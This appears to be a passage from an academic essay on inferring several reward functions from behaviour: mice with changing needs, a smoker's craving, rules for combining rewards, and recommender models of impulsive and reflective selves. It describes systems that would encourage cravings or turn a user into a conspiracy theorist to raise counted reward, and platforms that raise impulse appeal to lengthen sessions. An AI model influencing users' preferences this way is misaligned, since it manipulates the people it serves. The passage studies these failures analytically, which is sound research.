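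Changing needs are the best-supported explanation when the inferred components don't compete for control. A mouse that drinks and then goes home has one body, one memory of the maze and probably one way of planning routes. What it learns while looking for water can help it find its way back. If thirst is part of the animal's state, a single reward can explain why the "thirsty" component disappears when water is plentiful, with no need for a second agent. If the mouse also drank before a long rest because it expected to be thirsty later, that would be further evidence that one agent manages all its needs.

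This explanation can also account for some conflicts. The smoker in the example always values the cigarette at 4 and the later benefit at 10, and only the delays change. A method that assumed exponential discounting might infer two rewards from that one pair of values. We could describe the result as a conflict between the smoker's earlier and later selves, but those selves would have the same goals and would not match the inferred components.

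Changing needs currently explain the mice's behavior better than subagents do, because they account for the results and nobody has shown one component acting against another. The smoker is a better candidate for having subagents, but most of the evidence comes from the precautions people take against their own cravings. None of the inverse reinforcement learning experiments described here let its subjects take such precautions.

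## Acting on several inferred rewards

Whether two components are subagents or one agent's changing needs may not matter to someone who only wants to copy the behaviour. In imitation learning, as Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the inferred preferences don't have to match the demonstrator's intentions as long as they help the learner imitate. An assistant that acts on the demonstrator's behalf does need the right preferences, and if it has inferred several rewards, it must also decide how to combine them. It could:

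- serve the component now in control
- maximise an average of the rewards
- plan for one agent whose needs change
- look for terms that several parties could accept.

### The averaging rule

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues derive the second option for a learner that sees one new demonstration, produced by a single component, and must then act well by that component's reward. Let $w_k$ be component $k$'s responsibility for the demonstration, and let $f_\pi(s,a)$ be the expected discounted number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. The policy's value under reward $r_k$ is the sum of $f_\pi(s,a)\,r_k(s,a)$ over all states and actions, so its expected value is

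$$\sum_k w_k \sum_{s,a} f_\pi(s,a)\,r_k(s,a) = \sum_{s,a} f_\pi(s,a) \sum_k w_k\,r_k(s,a)$$

We can change the order of the sums because $f_\pi$ doesn't depend on $k$. The best policy therefore maximises the averaged reward $\bar r = \sum_k w_k r_k$, and the learner needs to solve only one planning problem. The derivation keeps the probabilities fixed, so a learner that could watch for longer before acting might do better.

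The rule is meant for uncertainty about which single reward is right, not for dividing benefits between parties. Suppose an assistant is 90 percent sure that the passenger in a taxi is Ann, who is in a hurry, and not Ben, who gets carsick. Giving Ann's wishes nine times the weight of Ben's is a sensible gamble. But if both are in the taxi, the 90 percent is irrelevant to how much Ben's comfort should count. As evidence about a single passenger accumulates, one probability approaches 1 and the other person's wishes lose nearly all their weight, which would be strange if both people were there.

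### The scale of each reward

After the animal in the corridor steps right, right and left, the water component has a responsibility of 0.9 and the nest component 0.1. Suppose an assistant can bring the animal either water or bedding. Water is worth 1 under the water reward and 0 under the nest reward, and bedding is the reverse. The averages, weighted by responsibility, are 0.9 for water and 0.1 for bedding, so the assistant brings water. Multiplying the nest reward by any factor above 9 reverses the choice. With a factor of 20, for example, the average for bedding becomes $0.1 \times 20 = 2$, which exceeds the 0.9 for water.

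A perfect maximiser would behave the same before and after the multiplication, so we could not use its behaviour to choose between the two versions. If we know $\beta$, we can infer the reward's scale from a Boltzmann policy. With $\beta = 1$, multiplying the nest component's gap of 2.2 between action values by 20 would make that component step left practically every time. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that a known $\beta$ leaves no freedom to rescale the reward. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues use $\beta = 0.5$ for every component, which puts all their rewards on one scale.

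The relative scale of the rewards can't be recovered if the components differ in how reliably they choose. A nest component with a reward 20 times as large and a $\beta$ of 0.05 takes the same steps as the original, because the policy depends only on the product of the two. Suppose a mouse steps towards the water with probability 0.95 when thirsty and towards the nest with probability 0.70 when tired. If the assistant assumes that $\beta$ is 1 for both, it infers gaps of 2.94 and 0.85 and would conclude that reaching the water matters about 3.5 times as much to the mouse as going home, though tiredness may only make the mouse careless.

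Asking people to compare outcomes has the same problem. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) models such comparisons and recovers the total reward of each outcome up to an added constant, but its model also contains a $\beta$.

### Why shaping terms cancel

The ambiguity described earlier does not affect the averaging rule. In that ambiguity, rewards that fit the same policy differ by a term $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s') \mid s,a] - \Phi(s)$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state. Skalse and colleagues call adding this term potential shaping.

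If each component has its own $\Phi_k$, the averaged reward contains a shaping term with $\bar\Phi = \sum_k w_k \Phi_k$. Along any path, these terms add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\bar\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \bar\Phi(s_t)\big) = -\bar\Phi(s_0)$$

because each positive term cancels the next negative one. The assistant's policy can't affect the starting state $s_0$, so shaping changes the value of every policy by the same amount and the best policy stays the same.

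We can therefore use the simplest reward for each component, the logarithm of its policy divided by its $\beta$. Apart from shaping terms, the averaged reward is

$$\bar r(s,a) = \sum_k \frac{w_k}{\beta_k} \ln \pi_k(a \mid s)$$

Behaviour can reveal every term on the right-hand side except $\beta_k$. In the corridor, with $\beta = 1$ for both components, a step right scores −0.33 and a step left −2.08, so the assistant goes right. If the nest component's $\beta$ is 0.05 instead, a step right scores −4.70 and a step left −2.28, so the assistant goes left.

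As with the wheeled toy, the terms may no longer cancel if the environment changes.

### The mouse and the smoker

Suppose a mouse is heading home, and its steps give the "tired" component a responsibility of 0.9. An assistant has time either to warm the nest, which is worth 1 to a tired mouse, or to refill the water port, which is worth 2 to a thirsty one. The mouse has a 0.8 chance of becoming thirsty later.

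An assistant that serves the component in control warms the nest. So does one that averages over the components, because warming the nest scores 0.9 and refilling the water port scores $0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$. But 0.1 is the probability that the mouse is thirsty now, and the decision depends on whether it will need water tonight. An assistant that plans for one agent whose needs change scores warming the nest at 1 and refilling the port at $0.8 \times 2 = 1.6$, so it refills the port. This seems the right choice if thirst and tiredness are needs of the same animal.

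The smoker's case is harder. As before, smoking has a reward of 4 under the craving component and −10 under the health component, and the craving has a 0.8 chance of taking control in the evening. An assistant can now lock the cigarettes in a box, with a penalty of 1. If it serves whichever component is in control, it locks the box in the morning and opens it when the craving takes over in the evening, so the smoker incurs the penalty and smokes anyway. Averaging the rewards by responsibility has the same result once the smoker's behaviour clearly shows which component is active.

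The assistant could give the two components equal, fixed weights instead. Smoking is then worth $0.5 \times 4 - 0.5 \times 10 = -3$, and the box stays locked. These weights divide benefits between two parties and are no longer probabilities. Multiplying the craving's reward by 20 would make the total positive and open the box.

An assistant can reach opposite plans for the same agent. If it counts the reward of whichever component is active, it leaves the cigarettes out, for an expected gain of 3.2. If it attributes the craving to steep discounting, it should keep the box locked, because the later benefit is larger.

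Counting the active component's reward also gives the assistant a reason to encourage cravings, since making a craving certain would raise the expected gain from 3.2 to 4. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar case. Bob doesn't want a system to show him conspiracy theories, and the first one has a reward of −100. It also changes his preferences, so each later one has a reward of 100. A system that plans more than two steps ahead and counts Bob's reward at each moment will turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues add that including his preferences in the state doesn't settle which of those preferences to use when judging the result.

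They also propose a rule that fits the fourth option. The assistant may choose only policies that score at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function. Among these, it picks one where raising any reward would lower another. The rule never compares the size of one reward with another, so multiplying one by 20 has no effect. For the smoker, it rules out the box, which would leave the craving component with −1 instead of an expected 3.2. It would allow a nicotine lozenge worth 5 to the craving and −2 to health, because both components score it higher than a cigarette.

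| Assistant's rule | Mouse | Smoker |
|---|---|---|
| Serve the component in control | Warm the nest | Lock the box, then open it |
| Average by responsibility | Warm the nest | Lock the box, then open it |
| Plan for one agent, counting the active component's reward | Refill the water | Leave the cigarettes out |
| Find terms that no component rejects | Either job | Offer a lozenge, or do nothing |

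The fourth rule doesn't determine which of the mouse's two jobs to do, because each helps one component and harms neither. Its result also depends on what "doing nothing" means. If there were no cigarettes in the house to begin with, the rule could forbid buying them because doing so would score worse on the health component. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including this one, and find that each either encourages unwanted influence or is too cautious to be of much use.

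Real parties could agree on weights. If they have the same beliefs, a fixed weighted sum of their rewards is enough, according to *Servant of Many Masters* (2017). The formula looks like the averaging rule, but the parties set the weights by agreement. If their beliefs differ, Critch (2017) shows in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that the weights must shift towards whoever predicts events better. Suppose two parties start with equal weights, and one gives a craving tonight a probability of 0.8 while the other gives it 0.4. If the craving comes, the first party's weight becomes twice the second's. Both could accept this in advance because each expects to predict better.

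### Two selves on a platform

Online platforms already act on preferences they infer from behaviour. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan model a user with two selves who looks at one item after another. After each item, the reflective self wants to continue with probability $q$. As long as it wants to continue, each item is worth $v$ on average, and the same time spent elsewhere is worth 1. With probability $p$, an item appeals to the impulsive self, and the user then continues to the next item even if the reflective self wants to stop.

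The reflective self wants $1/(1-q)$ items on average, with a net gain of $v-1$ each. The impulsive self adds $p/(1-p)$ more, each at a loss of 1. The average session length $T$ and the reflective self's net utility $S$ are therefore

$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad S = \frac{v-1}{1-q} - \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The reflective self decides whether to visit, and stays away if $S$ would be negative. The table uses $v = 3$ and $q = 0.5$.

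| Appeal to impulse, $p$ | Average session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (no visit) | 0 |

A platform that treats longer sessions as a sign of happier users will raise $p$ to 0.8, where the user gains nothing from visiting. If $p$ rises above 0.8, the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can vary only $p$, the longest sessions give the user zero utility. Session length is a better guide to utility when little of the content appeals to impulse and all of it has similar value.

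The platform can't tell which self kept the user there, even from the full distribution of session lengths. In this model, a session's length is the sum of two random waiting times, minus one. Swapping $p$ and $q$ only swaps the two times, so every session length is as likely as before. But the utility is 3.75 with $q = 0.5$ and $p = 0.2$, and 1.5 with the values swapped. Swapping the components' labels doesn't affect predictions of behaviour, but here it changes what the platform should do.

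Later methods use more data to separate the selves. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, look at when users return. In their model, each session at an earlier time $t'$ temporarily raises the rate of new visits at time $t$:

$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t' < t}\Big(a_1 d_1 e^{-d_1(t-t')} + a_2 d_2 e^{-d_2(t-t')}\Big)$$

Here $\mu$ is a base rate, the impulsive self's influence has size $a_1$ and fades at rate $d_1$, and the reflective self's has size $a_2$ and fades at rate $d_2$. Both sizes depend on the session's content. Agarwal and colleagues prove that one can identify the two influences from visit times if, among other conditions, $d_1$ and $d_2$ differ and the content doesn't depend on when the user visited before. In their simulations $d_1$ is 4 and $d_2$ is 1, so after one unit of time the impulsive self's influence has fallen to 2 percent of its starting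 strength and the reflective self's to 37 percent.

Agarwal and colleagues assume that the slower influence is the reflective one, reasoning that people keep returning to what is useful to them. The data don't show this. The model excludes long-term addiction, so it would work poorly for a smoker whose craving lasts for years. They tested the method only on synthetic data.

*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) combines choices with ratings. Each film has an enrichment value $u$ and a temptation value $m$. Users choose films by $\lambda_C u + (1-\lambda_C)m$ and rate them by $\lambda_F u + (1-\lambda_F)m$. Suppose a documentary has $u = 8$ and $m = 2$, and a thriller has $u = 3$ and $m = 9$. With $\lambda_C = 0.25$ and $\lambda_F = 0.75$, the user picks the thriller (7.5 to 3.5) but rates the documentary higher (6.5 to 4.5).

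Swapping enrichment and temptation, and replacing each $\lambda$ with $1-\lambda$, would produce the same choices and ratings. Anwar and colleagues rule this out by assuming that enrichment counts for more in ratings than in choices. Their recommender gave users more enrichment than its competitors did, both in simulations and in a test based on real film ratings. But the clicks in that test were simulated, and the researchers assumed that the ratings measured only enrichment, so the test doesn't show that their model correctly separates the two values in real users.

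### Whose reward should count

One objection to weighting each component by how often it is in control is that frequency doesn't measure moral weight. A craving doesn't become more important to a person's welfare by returning more often, and a rare wish to see a doctor may matter a great deal. Recorded behaviour can also exaggerate how long a component is in control. If a person opens one item an hour during ten hours under the reflective component and 20 items during one hour under the impulsive component, the impulsive component accounts for two thirds of the record but only an eleventh of the time. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) describes such a bias towards fast, emotional reactions in the data that recommender systems learn from.

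*Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) recommends attending to "considered" preferences, the choices people would make with adequate information, better options and enough self-control. But any weighting other than frequency needs evidence beyond the behaviour itself. Kleinberg and colleagues assume at the outset, rather than infer from the sessions, that the reflective self's preferences are the user's actual ones. Carroll and colleagues point out that interpreting the same mathematical model differently can make an unwelcome influence seem desirable. An impulse to stop working and call a friend could have the same $p$ and $q$ as an impulse to watch another video.

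Surveys can supply some of the missing evidence. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users how long they want to spend on a platform and comparing their answers with how long they stay. In the example with swapped values, the user wants two items on average in one case and 1.25 in the other, so the answers would distinguish the two cases. Users could also try to signal their wishes through behaviour, but *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) shows that this can be difficult. If tempting content keeps a user on the platform twice as long as the content they prefer, they must turn down the tempting content more than half the time before a platform that maximises engagement has a reason to stop recommending it.

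Survey answers also need interpretation, because they can depend on the person's state when answering. A smoker surveyed after breakfast may ask for a locked box, then ask for the key at nine in the evening. Asking at both times would show whether the answers conflict, but the assistant would still need a reason to trust one over the other.
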